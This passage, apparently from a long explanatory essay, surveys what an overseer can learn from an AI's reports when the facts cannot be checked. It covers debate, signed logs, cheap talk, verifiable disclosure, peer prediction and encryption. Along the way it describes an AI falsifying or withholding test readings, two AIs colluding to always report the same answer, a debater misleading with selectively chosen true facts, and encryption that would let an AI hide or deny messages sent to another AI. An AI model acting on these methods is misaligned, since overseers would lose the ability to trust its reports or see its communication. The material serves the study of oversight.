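Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that a formula for the correct answer can be built from the verifier's rule by replacing the debaters' alternating moves with AND and OR gates. If the rule uses no bits of the input, neither does the formula, so it gives the same answer for every input.

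When a judge also has some evidence of their own, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that the lowest error the judge can guarantee after a competitive debate equals the error without debate, assuming a limit on how strong the evidence can be. In the drug case, an overseer who releases every batch is wrong 10% of the time, and a debate between two AIs about a log that nobody can open cannot guarantee a lower error rate. The paper compares this with the "babbling equilibrium" in the economics of cheap talk, where senders face no penalty for any message and the listener has no reason to heed them.

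These results describe debaters who play as well as possible. Real debaters are often worse at lying, and a judge may benefit from their mistakes.

### Fifty premises at 99%

Real reports rarely depend on a single premise. A batch report may assume that the right person labelled the sample, that the solvent was fresh, that the instrument was calibrated and so on. If there are 50 such premises, each 99% likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all of them hold is

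$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

If a certificate depends on 50 premises, each independently 99% likely to be true, there is a 39% chance that at least one is false, even if the certificate's reasoning is flawless. To be 95% sure that all 50 are true, the overseer would need each premise to be about 99.9% reliable.

This result assumes that the premises are independent. If one faulty component would make all 50 premises false together, the chance that they all hold could be as high as 99%. If at most one could be false at a time, it would be 50%. An overseer who knows only how reliable each premise is cannot tell where the actual chance falls in this range.

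Zhang and colleagues work out similar products for a person who checks an AI's claim in a series of rounds. Let $q$ be the most often that a false claim passes a check when the person performs it correctly, let $c$ be the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly, and let $a$ now be the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs. Then

$$\text{a false claim passes one round with probability at most } 1 - c(1-q),$$

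$$\text{a true claim passes } n \text{ rounds with probability at least } (ac)^n.$$

These formulas assume that $a$, $c$ and $q$ are the same in every round. Adding rounds lowers both figures, so it protects better against false claims but also gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident.

In one example, a person checks an AI's multiplication of two large tables of numbers. A quick random test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under assumed figures for human reliability, a person who runs five tests accepts a wrong product at most about 3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Checking works less well when each check covers little of the claim. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the organizer checks them one at a time at random. If only one requirement fails, a correct check has a 1% chance of finding it. With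 human reliability of $c = 0.9$, the organizer needs 332 passed checks to keep false acceptance below 5%, and the guaranteed minimum chance that a correct schedule passes them all is practically zero. With $c = 0.999$ and an AI that always answers properly, 299 checks are enough, and a correct schedule has at least a 74% chance of passing them all.

These error rates come from the checking, and the overseer can lower them with better checks or more of them. The 39% comes from possible errors in the records of speaker and room availability that the organizer checks the schedule against. If a record lists a speaker as free on Tuesday when she has already gone home, all 332 checks can pass and the session will still have no speaker. If the schedule depends on 50 records that are each 99% reliable, more checks against those records cannot raise the organizer's confidence above 61%. Zhang and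 colleagues acknowledge that checking a source the AI retrieved does not show that the source is correct.

### What signatures and logs confirm

Cryptography offers several ways to make records more trustworthy. They confirm different things, and each leaves something for the overseer to take on trust.

| Tool | What it confirms | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular secret key signed exactly this text | The text is true, and only the right party has the key |
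| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered or removed an entry since it went into the log without leaving a trace | The entries were true at the start, and nothing relevant is missing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover has hidden data that pass a stated check | The hidden data describe the world correctly |

Blockchain developers have long dealt with this limit in practice. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and that is very hard to change afterwards. Suppose a program running on a blockchain insures farmers and automatically pays out if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. Anyone can confirm that the program applied the rule correctly to a rainfall figure of 12 millimetres, but they cannot tell from the blockchain how much rain fell. The program has to get the figure from an outside supplier, which developers call an oracle. Unlike the theorists' oracle,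 which is assumed to give true answers, this kind can be mistaken or dishonest. Developers call this the oracle problem.

*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) reviews attempts to solve the oracle problem. An early service called Oraclize proved cryptographically that its data came unaltered from a named source, but not that the source was right. Another project, Orisi, used several reporters, but they could collude, and one person could pose as many reporters. Some price feeds average prices over time to remove sudden jumps, although a jump is sometimes the real price. Caldarelli concludes that AI can help to filter data and spot anomalies but cannot remove the reliance on inputs that nobody can verify.

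He also gives an example in which a simple signature works well. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has put signed academic records on the Bitcoin blockchain. Anyone can post a fake MIT diploma there, but only MIT can add MIT's signature. People believe the graduate passed the exams because they trust MIT, not because the signature shows it.

Signatures can help the drug inspector in the same way. If the instrument signs every reading with a key that the AI cannot reach, the AI can no longer produce a signed 0.02 when the instrument showed 0.07, so the two worlds now allow different messages. Chiesa and colleagues use signatures to get around their own impossibility theorem. If the laboratory signs its test results, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results supporting its claim, and the partner never has to see the molecule or contact the laboratory. They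 note that everyone must then trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its key secret. This is often worthwhile, since a laboratory may have less to gain from a false result than the company does, and inspectors can visit it.

A test result with a valid signature can still be misleading. Suppose a contaminated batch passes a noisy test one time in ten. An AI that tests it five times has about a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can report only that signed result. A tamper-evident log of every test would reveal the failures, provided the AI cannot run tests outside it. Neither the signature nor the log helps if the AI can submit a clean sample from another batch or interfere with the sensor, because the instrument will then sign a reading that is wrong about the batch.

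### Judging the AI instead of its report

People often learn from others whose claims they cannot check, which the two-worlds argument may seem to rule out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes this as assessing the testifiers instead of the issue.

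The usual objections to the two-worlds argument all rely on evidence about the AI or the world that, by assumption, the overseer does not have.

By asking many questions, an overseer can catch a liar who has not planned far enough ahead to keep the answers consistent. This does not work on the dishonest company in the proof by Chiesa and colleagues, which describes a possible world in full detail and never contradicts itself. Questions also help when the overseer can check the answers against something already known. For example, asking how warm the laboratory was during the test is useful if the building keeps its own temperature records. In both cases where questioning helps, the overseer relies on evidence beyond the answers themselves, either knowledge of the AI's limits or independent records.

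An overseer could also judge each side by how well it argues. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every point and the other cannot, the first probably knows more, although he warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. But an expert who knows more may still be dishonest. An AI that has seen the reading of 0.07 may be especially well prepared to argue for 0.02.

Another response is to ask more AIs. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this helps. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the first and second adviser's agreement with a claim $H$. After hearing $X$, the overseer should multiply the odds of $H$ by

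$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the odds that a batch is safe start at 9 to 1, and an AI that admits 80% of contaminations reports that the batch is safe. That report is five times as likely for a safe batch as for a contaminated one, so it raises the odds to 45 to 1. If a second AI only reads the first one's report, and approves 80% of such reports whether or not the batch is safe, its approval leaves the odds at 45 to 1. If the second AI instead draws on hidden evidence by testing its own sample, and also reports that the batch is safe, the odds rise to 225 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. This assumes that the second AI is as reliable as the first and that their errors are unrelated.

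In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent. A follower's agreement can be informative, for instance when the follower is good at recognizing which laboratories do careful work. The ratio is then above 1, because the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The formula still gives the right answer, but the overseer needs some reason to think the follower has this skill.

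Goldman thinks reputation is probably the best evidence a novice can get. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people in 2000 could not judge it, but anyone there that day will know whether it was right. A forecaster who is repeatedly right must know something, and novices can see this without learning astronomy. They can also give some credit to people whom proven experts have trained or recommended.

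An AI earns a good reputation only by reporting accurately on batches whose logs or samples somebody later examines. That record may not carry over to the present case if the AI can tell which batches people will examine.

Later discovery also depends on evidence, which has not arrived yet. If contaminated medicine makes patients ill, people may discover the contamination, and an AI that expects this has a reason to be honest if it cares about the consequences. But many facts are never discovered. If the contamination raises the rate of a side effect from 1.0% to 1.1%, a hospital that treats a thousand patients can expect 11 cases instead of 10 and will not notice the difference.

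The remaining objection is that the AI may want what the overseer wants. Motives affect what people report. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI that wants only safe batches released will say different things in the two worlds, so its word is good evidence.

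Advisers who share only some of a decision maker's interests reveal only some of what they know. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models two informed senders who try to influence one decision maker. When the senders lose nothing by lying, one possible outcome is that the decision maker ignores both. Even in better outcomes, the decision maker never learns enough to choose correctly every time. When the senders lose something by lying, it is no longer possible for their messages to carry no information.

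An overseer who relies on shared interests or on a penalty for lying needs evidence that the AI has those interests or faces that penalty. The AI's assurance cannot provide this evidence, because an AI with other aims could give the same assurance. The overseer has to look at how the AI behaves when someone can check the facts, or at its internal workings.

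## How much access to the facts an overseer needs

Most overseers can see some of the facts. An inspector may have time to open ten logs out of a thousand, or may learn months later whether patients fell ill. An overseer with no access can do little against an AI that lies well. With access to every bit of a million-bit input, however, the judge of a debate about it can manage with about 20 lookups. The value of partial access depends a good deal on whether the overseer can choose what to look at, and on the AI's objectives.

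### Checking a long log with a few lookups

*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studies a verifier who can query individual bits of a file but cannot read all of it. A single prover claims that the file has some property. The usual rules of an interactive proof apply, except that the verifier has to reject only files that are $\varepsilon$-far from having the property. A file is $\varepsilon$-far if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of its bits would have to change to give it the property (Goldreich, 2026, *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*).

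A simple protocol shows why this is possible. Suppose an AI says that a log of a million yes-or-no entries meets some complicated standard, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The AI sends the verifier a full copy of the log. The verifier checks that the copy meets the standard, then compares 300 randomly chosen entries with the original. If the original is 1%-far from the standard, any copy that meets the standard differs from it in more than 10,000 places. The chance that 300 comparisons miss all of these differences is less than 5%.

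This saves lookups but not reading, since the verifier still has to read the whole copy. Rothblum and colleagues reduced both. Their protocol works for every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. For a file of $n$ bits, the verifier needs roughly $\sqrt{n}$ lookups and $\sqrt{n}$ bits of messages. That is about 1,000 of each for the million-entry log, leaving out slower-growing factors that could be large in practice. The verifier can trade one for the other while their product stays at roughly $n$, so 100 lookups would require about 10,000 bits of messages. Goldreich notes that, under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, no protocol can keep the product below the order of $n$ for every problem in NC.

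The verifier must still make the lookups in the real log, at places the prover could not predict, and the guarantee covers only files that are far from the standard. The number of lookups is always at least $1/\varepsilon$, so catching one false entry in a million would take about a million lookups. These proofs therefore suit claims about the bulk of a record, such as how many shipments arrived on time, but would not help with a single contaminant reading of 0.07. Debate can check such a reading with few lookups because an opponent who has seen the whole log can point to the entry.

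### Checking what an AI learned from data

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who claims to have trained a good model on plenty of good data and invites a buyer to try it. The buyer might test it on a few hundred fresh cases and find that it is right 85% of the time. The buyer would find it harder to tell whether 85% is good, because another model of the same kind might have reached 99%.

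*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) shows how a seller can sometimes prove that no better model of that kind exists. Suppose the model predicts that a vaccine shipment has spoiled if its temperature ever reached a certain cutoff, and it is wrong about 15% of shipments. The seller points out that 15% of all shipments stayed below 8 degrees and spoiled anyway, and that another 15% reached 12 degrees and did not spoil. A cutoff of 8 degrees or more is wrong about the whole first group, and a lower cutoff is wrong about the whole second group, so every cutoff is wrong at least 15% of the time. The buyer only has to confirm the two percentages, which takes a few hundred shipments.

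For rules made up of $d$ separate cutoffs, learning a good rule takes a number of samples proportional to $d$, while the verifier needs only about $\sqrt{d}$. The verifier's guarantee is slightly weaker, since the accepted rule may make up to about twice as many errors as the best one. But learning to that same standard without a prover still takes nearly $d$ samples, so the weaker guarantee does not explain why the verifier needs fewer.

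The verifier can also use data that is easier to get. Some rules appear hard to learn unless the learner can choose cases and ask for their answers. Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover do this, while the verifier has only random cases with their answers. The verifier tells the prover which answers to fetch and mixes in cases whose answers it already knows, so a prover who invents answers risks being caught. Later work, including *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), also considers verifiers who can choose their own cases but ask about far fewer of them than the prover does.

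Checking does not always take fewer samples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one class of rules for which it takes as many, apart from a logarithmic factor. In all their protocols, the verifier also has to draw its own samples from the real world. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training program correctly would not show whether the training data was skewed.

Two competing provers can reduce what an overseer must look up to a single value. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman consider an overseer who must choose the better of two models with help from two provers, one of whom is honest. In the simplest version, the overseer draws random cases and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the right answer is. If the provers disagree about a value, the overseer looks up that value, learns which prover lied, and uses the other's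 answers from then on.

A more elaborate version works even when the models differ only on very rare cases. The overseer still makes one lookup, and the chosen model's error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one. With a single prover, a comparable guarantee would require looking up almost every case. But the honest prover may have to do an enormous amount of work, and the overseer must be able to choose which case to look up. If two models differ on one case in a million, an overseer who gets only random cases needs on the order of a million to be sure of picking the better one, because a liar can pretend that the worse model is always right until a disputed case appears.

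The method also fails if both provers tell the same lie, since there is then no disagreement to investigate. Canetti and colleagues expect the guarantee to hold even if neither prover is inherently honest, as long as their goals are opposed.

### When the overseer has only the AI's word

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to send and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a better-informed sender's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

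Suppose an AI knows what a repair should cost, and any amount from \$0 to \$100,000 is equally likely. The manager wants to spend exactly that amount, but the AI would like her to spend \$10,000 more. If she believed precise figures, the AI would add \$10,000 to each, so she cannot trust them. But she can trust a vaguer message, in which the AI says "small job" if the repair should cost less than \$30,000 and "large job" otherwise. She then spends the middle of the range, \$15,000 or \$65,000. At a true cost of \$30,000, the AI would like her to spend \$40,000, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers the smaller budget when the true cost is lower than \$30,000 and the larger budget when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

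If the bias is \$5,000, three messages are possible, with boundaries at about \$13,000 and \$47,000. If it is \$25,000 or more, the manager learns nothing. How much an overseer without access to the facts can learn from an AI therefore depends on how closely the AI's aims match their own.

Matching aims do not guarantee success either. In the oversight game by Tong, the human and the AI share the same payoff but may not agree on what a message means. A robot in a warehouse is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator cannot see from the floor. If the bracket is sound, the expected payoff is +430. If it is damaged, there is a 90% chance of a toppled stack or a dropped item, and the expected payoff is −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so going ahead looks worthwhile:

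$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

She would want to stop the robot only if she put the chance of damage above about 34%. The robot knows the bracket is damaged and can ask her to review the action, at a cost of 100. But if she treats the request as routine, she will still expect +49 and approve. The robot foresees this, doesn't ask, and pulls down the stack.

Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. The operator can then infer the damage from the request, without having to see the sensor data, and she stops the robot, for a loss of 100 instead of 840. In Tong's example, the robot also assigns a 50% chance to the operator being the sort who would want to stop. The agreement is still worth $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ on average.

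The operator might also learn from experience, after a few stacks topple. Tong considers a robot that asks even when it expects her approval, to teach her to take its next request seriously. All of this depends on the robot and the operator sharing a payoff. A robot whose payoff depended only on speed would never ask, and the operator would take its silence to mean that the bracket was sound.

### Evidence that an AI can hide but not forge

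An overseer can learn much more when the AI can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published on it in 1981. Their central observation was that an informed party's silence can reveal what it is withholding.

Suppose an instrument signs each reading, so the AI can hide a reading but not alter it. Contamination ranges from level 1, the cleanest, to level 5, with all levels equally likely. The AI wants the overseer to think contamination is as low as possible. If the AI never showed readings, the overseer would assume the average, 3, so an AI with a 1 or a 2 would do better by showing it. Silence would then mean 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so an AI with a 3 would show it too. That would leave 4 and 5, and an AI with a 4 would rather show it than have the overseer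 guess 4.5. Only level 5 remains, so the overseer can treat silence as the worst possible reading.

For this to work, the overseer must know that there is a reading to show. If the instrument fails half the time, an AI with a bad reading can hide behind that possibility. When it shows levels 1 to 3 and hides 4 and 5, the average level behind a silence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5}{0.7} \approx 3.4.$$

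An AI with a reading of 3 still gains by showing it, but one with a 4 or a 5 now gains by staying silent. A separate record of when the instrument worked would restore the original result, even if it contained no readings, because an overseer who knows that a test took place can ask why its result is missing. This may be the kind of access that takes the least effort to provide, and it is easy to neglect.

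Competition between informed parties helps the overseer here in a way it cannot when they are free to lie. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that if informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests and can prove what they know, a decision maker need not even draw inferences from what each party leaves out. Suppose one AI shows the overseer a single passed test. A second AI with the same records, whose goal is to have the batch held, will show the four failed ones.

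Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi showed in 1995 that much weaker evidence can be enough. The second AI only needs to always be able to produce evidence that contradicts a false claim, even if it cannot prove the whole truth. If the true reading is 0.07 and the first AI claims 0.02, the second might have only a signed alarm record showing that the level went above 0.05. That record refutes the claim without proving the true reading. The overseer can believe the first AI unless the second refutes it. The scheme fails if the two AIs' goals favor the same outcome, or if there is no evidence against some false claims.

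### Choosing one fact to check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, asked how well a listener can decide after checking only one of two facts. The speaker knows both facts, always wants the listener to say yes, and can say anything. One of their examples fits the drug batch. Two quality tests each give a score from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The overseer should release the batch if the scores add up to at least 7, which is true of 10 combinations. The AI knows both scores, but the overseer has time to look up only one.

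An overseer who holds every batch is wrong in 10 cases out of 25, or 40%. An overseer who ignores the AI does best to use the check on the first score and release the batch if it is 4 or 5, which is wrong in six cases, or 24%. The overseer does better by telling the AI to name a test with a score of 5, checking that score, and releasing the batch only if it is a 5. This rule wrongly holds batches that score (3, 4), (4, 3) or (4, 4) and wrongly releases those that score (1, 5) or (5, 1), so it is wrong in five cases, or 20%.

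No rule does better. To see why, take a batch that scores (4, 4), which the overseer should release. If the overseer does so after checking that the first score is 4, an AI with a (4, 2) batch can make the same statement and pass the same check. If the overseer checks the second score instead, a (2, 4) batch gets through. Whatever the overseer does, there must be at least one error among these three batches. If the overseer decides at random, the three chances of error add up to at least 1. The 25 combinations contain five such groups with no overlap:

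| Should release | Should hold, same first score | Should hold, same second score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 5) |
| (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) |

The overseer makes at least one error in each row, so five is the minimum. Although the AI always wants a release, its statement prevented one error in 25 cases by directing the check to the more useful score.

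A random check does worse here. If the AI has to state both scores and the overseer checks one at random, every batch that should be held, except (1, 1), has a 50% chance of being released. That makes seven errors on average, or 28%.

Random checks do help when neither fact means much without the other. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. Suppose each witness gives one of ten possible times, all pairs are equally likely, and the judge should release the suspect only if the times differ. Releasing everyone is wrong 10% of the time. If the lawyer can predict which witness the judge will check, the best rule lowers this only to 9%. If the lawyer has to state both times before the judge tosses a coin to choose the witness, the error rate falls to 5%, because a lawyer whose witnesses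 agree has to lie about at least one of them, and the judge has at least an even chance of checking a witness he lied about. Whenever there are two facts and the judge can check one, some rule keeps the probability of error to 1/3 or less.

### Waiting for the outcome, or asking several informants

Sometimes the overseer cannot check a fact now but will see the outcome later. A scoring rule rewards or penalizes a forecast once the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, an AI that gives a probability $r$ that a batch will prove contaminated receives a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if it does and $r^2$ if it does not. If the AI's real estimate is $p$, its expected penalty is

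$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $r = p$. An AI that believes the chance is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it says so and 0.1825 if it says 5%. The difference is small, and an AI that gains more than that from the batch's release will still understate the risk. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh whatever else the AI wants.

The overseer needs to observe only some of the outcomes. If it tests one batch in twenty and multiplies the penalty by twenty, the expected penalty stays the same, provided the AI cannot tell which batches the overseer will test.

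If the overseer will never learn the outcome, it can compare informants' reports with each other. In peer prediction, each informant's reward depends on how well its report predicts another's. Suppose 10% of batches are contaminated, and a test comes out positive for 80% of contaminated samples and 10% of clean ones. Two AIs test separate samples from the same batch. An AI whose test is positive should think there is a 43% chance that the other's is too, compared with 12% if its own test is negative. The overseer converts each report into the corresponding forecast and calculates its Brier score, using the other AI's report as the outcome. If the other AI is honest, an AI with a positive test expects a penalty of about 0.25 for reporting it truthfully and 0.34 for reporting a negative result.

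The two AIs can do much better by agreeing to always report a negative test. Each then receives a penalty of about 0.014 every time, compared with an average of 0.127 for honest reporting. The overseer sees that the two AIs always agree but learns nothing about the batch.

Peer prediction in this form also requires the overseer to know how reliable the tests are, but the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not. Each member of a large group gives an answer and forecasts how many others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than the group forecast earn a bonus, as do accurate forecasts. If 30% report contamination when the average forecast was 20%, that answer scores $\ln(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.41$, while "safe" scores $\ln(0.7/0.8) \approx -0.13$. People tend to take their own experience as a sign of what others have seen, so someone who has seen contamination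 expects the group to underestimate how many others have seen it, and expects an honest answer to score well. But if everyone says "safe" and forecasts that everyone else will, no answer is more common than forecast, and the overseer learns nothing from the answers.

Several copies of one AI make poor informants for either method, because they share the same training and may settle on the same false answer without communicating.

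Researchers have begun to train language models with such scores. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues gave a model the usual reward for a correct answer plus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. The model's confidence became more accurate and its answers got no worse, though this method needs questions with known answers. In 2026, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on peer prediction, which doesn't need known answers. This training restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost in earlier malicious training, even though a far smaller model computed the reward.

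### True statements chosen for their effect

An overseer can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. Suppose the inspection records list 40 serious defects, 30 from poor design and 10 from poor maintenance. The debater can win by presenting only the ten maintenance defects. Everything it says is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge may wrongly conclude that maintenance is the main problem. The opponent, who argues that the bridge is safe, has no reason to mention the other 30 defects.

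The paper's theorem concerns a narrower case, based on the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a long calculation and Bob can challenge any report. Alice also knows the answer to another yes-or-no question. She shifts every probability up by a small amount $\Delta$ if that answer is yes, and down by $\Delta$ if it is no. Bob and the verifier estimate the probabilities by sampling, so they cannot reliably detect very small shifts. In the most favourable case, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points leave Alice's chance of winning almost unchanged.

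Over $T$ steps, the transcript's information about the other question grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about that question. At a shift $\Delta$ of 0.04 percentage points, reaching that share takes on the order of six million steps, so the effect matters only in very long debates. The theorem also measures only how much a transcript can reveal, and doesn't show that a debater can mislead a judge.

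As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady bias across the last $W$ reports, even if each report is accurate enough to pass alone. A window of 256 reports is enough to catch the shift in this example. Alice would then win at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a correct claim would still win at least 60% of the time. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the verifier more to check.

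That remedy doesn't help in the bridge example, because the debater's ten defects are all real and none of the numbers is skewed. The overseer could hold a second debate about what caused the damage, in which an opponent would gain by bringing up the other 30. But someone would first have to realize that the cause was in question.

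## Measuring information for an overseer with limited computing time

An overseer who has a complete log may still lack the computing time to get anything out of it. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, takes no account of this. It starts from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record which of several possible messages $M$ occurred:

$$H(M) = \sum_m p(m)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(m)}$$

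If $M$ is equally likely to be any of the 16 four-bit strings, its entropy is 4 bits. Something the overseer sees, $C$, carries information about $M$ to the extent that it lowers this figure:

$$I(M;C) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

Here $H(M \mid C)$ is the average entropy of $M$ that remains once the overseer has $C$. If $C$ fits only one possible message, this entropy is zero and $C$ carries all 4 bits, even if finding that message would take a billion years.

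### Two encrypted messages

Suppose an AI encrypts a four-bit message to another AI with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The AI flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The overseer has only the encrypted message, or ciphertext, which is 1011. This ciphertext could have come from the message 0001 with the key 1010, or from 1110 with the key 0101. Each of the other 14 possible messages also has a key that fits. The ciphertext therefore carries no information about the message, and more computing time would not help. If the AI reveals a key, the overseer cannot tell whether the AI used it.

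With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but decrypting it requires a secret key. In a toy version of RSA, the public key could be the number 8,633 and the exponent 5. The AI writes the message 0001 as 1 and appends two random digits, say 37, to make 137. It raises 137 to the fifth power, divides the result by 8,633 and sends the remainder, 8,449.

No other number below 8,633 gives that remainder, so only one message could have produced this ciphertext, which therefore carries all 4 bits. The overseer could recover the message by trying all 1,600 combinations of a message and two digits. With a full-sized key and many more random digits, that search would be infeasible for a scheme believed secure. But the AI can reveal the message, 1, and the random digits, 37, and the overseer can repeat the calculation. If the result is 8,449, the message was 0001.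 The random digits matter because without them the overseer could encrypt all 16 messages and see which one matched.

Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme is secure. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards.

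Ciphertexts from a one-time pad and from a secure public-key scheme both look like noise to an overseer with limited computing time. The asymmetry between the AI and the overseer is computational only in the public-key case, and only in that case can the AI supply a certificate that the overseer can check.

Even then, the certificate works only if the scheme commits the sender to one message, as standard ones do. *Deniable Encryption*, by Canetti, Dwork and colleagues, describes schemes that let the sender lie afterwards about which message they sent. In the simplest version, the sender transmits a random string to mean 0 and a string that only looks random to mean 1. The receiver has a secret that tells the two apart. A sender who meant 1 can later claim to have picked the string at random, and nobody without the secret can refute this. More elaborate versions also let a sender who meant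 0 claim to have meant 1.

The receiver still decrypts almost every message correctly, so the ciphertext carries nearly full Shannon information, and an overseer with unlimited time could read it. But even an honest sender cannot convince the overseer by revealing the random choices used in encryption, because a dishonest sender could have produced equally plausible ones. In Canetti and colleagues' main public-key scheme, halving an observer's chance of detecting a lie doubles the length of the ciphertext.

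### Knowledge as what the receiver could not have computed

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed a way to describe what knowledge a message gives a receiver with limited computing time. They contrasted it with earlier work in which everyone has unlimited computing power and the unknown is an event that only some people saw, such as a coin toss. Anyone who missed the toss has to consider two possible worlds, as the drug inspector does. In their model, everyone has the object being studied, such as a large number, and a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not have done alone.

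This can differ from Shannon information in both directions, as examples from Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, show.

| Message | Shannon information | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ random bits | $n$ bits | None, since the receiver could have tossed coins |
| A string of $n$ ones | None | None |
| The prime factors of a large number that the receiver has | None, since the number determines its factors | A great deal |

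*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) illustrates the idea with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The call would be a waste of time if the reporter could produce the same conversations, with the same probabilities, at a typewriter. The paper's definition of a zero-knowledge proof applies this standard to everything except the claim itself. A verifier who takes the claim as true must be able to generate, without the prover, essentially the same distribution of transcripts as the real exchange.

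One of their examples uses squares modulo 15, which are the remainders left when square numbers are divided by 15. The only ones that share no factor with 15 are 1 and 4. To test a prover's claim that 2 is not a square modulo 15, the verifier secretly picks a random number $r$ that shares no factor with 15, and tosses a coin to decide whether to send the remainder of $r^2$ or $2r^2$. The prover has to say which one it received. The remainder of $r^2$ is always 1 or 4 and the remainder of $2r^2$ is always 2 or 8, so an honest prover is always right. If the prover had made the same claim about 4, the verifier would send the remainder of $r^2$ or $4r^2$. Each is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so the prover would have to guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

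A verifier who follows the rules already knows the answer to every question it asks, so it learns only that the claim is true. But a verifier could cheat by sending 7 without knowing whether it is a square modulo 15. This is easy to work out for 15, but if the modulus is hundreds of digits long, the prover's answer might be something the verifier could not have computed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore include steps in their full protocol that prevent this.

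Whether two sources are "essentially the same" also depends on who is comparing them. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a sample from one of two sources and must say which one it came from. They vary the size of the sample and the judge's computing time. Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if a judge with unlimited time but a limited sample can do little better than guess. They are computationally indistinguishable if a judge whose time is also limited can do little better than guess. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows the difference. A judge with unlimited time could run the generator on every possible seed and see whether any produced the string. If the generator is secure, a judge with limited time cannot tell the string from coin tosses.

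Counting knowledge in bits proved harder than defining when there is none. In the 1985 version, a reporter who could make up a realistic conversation with probability 1/4 would gain at most 2 bits from the call, since $1/4 = 2^{-2}$. Goldreich and Petrank explain why this count, which the 1989 version left out, does not work. Suppose a prover reveals, half the time, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and otherwise sends nothing. Finding such a route can be extremely hard, yet by this count the prover gives away at most one bit, the same limit as for a prover who says only whether a route exists.

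Goldreich and Petrank propose several replacements. Under the one they find most intuitive, a conversation yields at most $k$ bits of knowledge if the receiver could efficiently compute everything it gained with the help of $k$ bits from someone else. A thousand-page report that the overseer could have efficiently written from a ten-bit hint therefore conveys at most ten bits of knowledge. Small disclosures can still add up. If a prover reveals only the last bit of a square root modulo a number each time the receiver asks, each answer conveys at most one bit, but the receiver can factor the number after about as many answers as the number has binary digits.

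### Information that a limited observer can use

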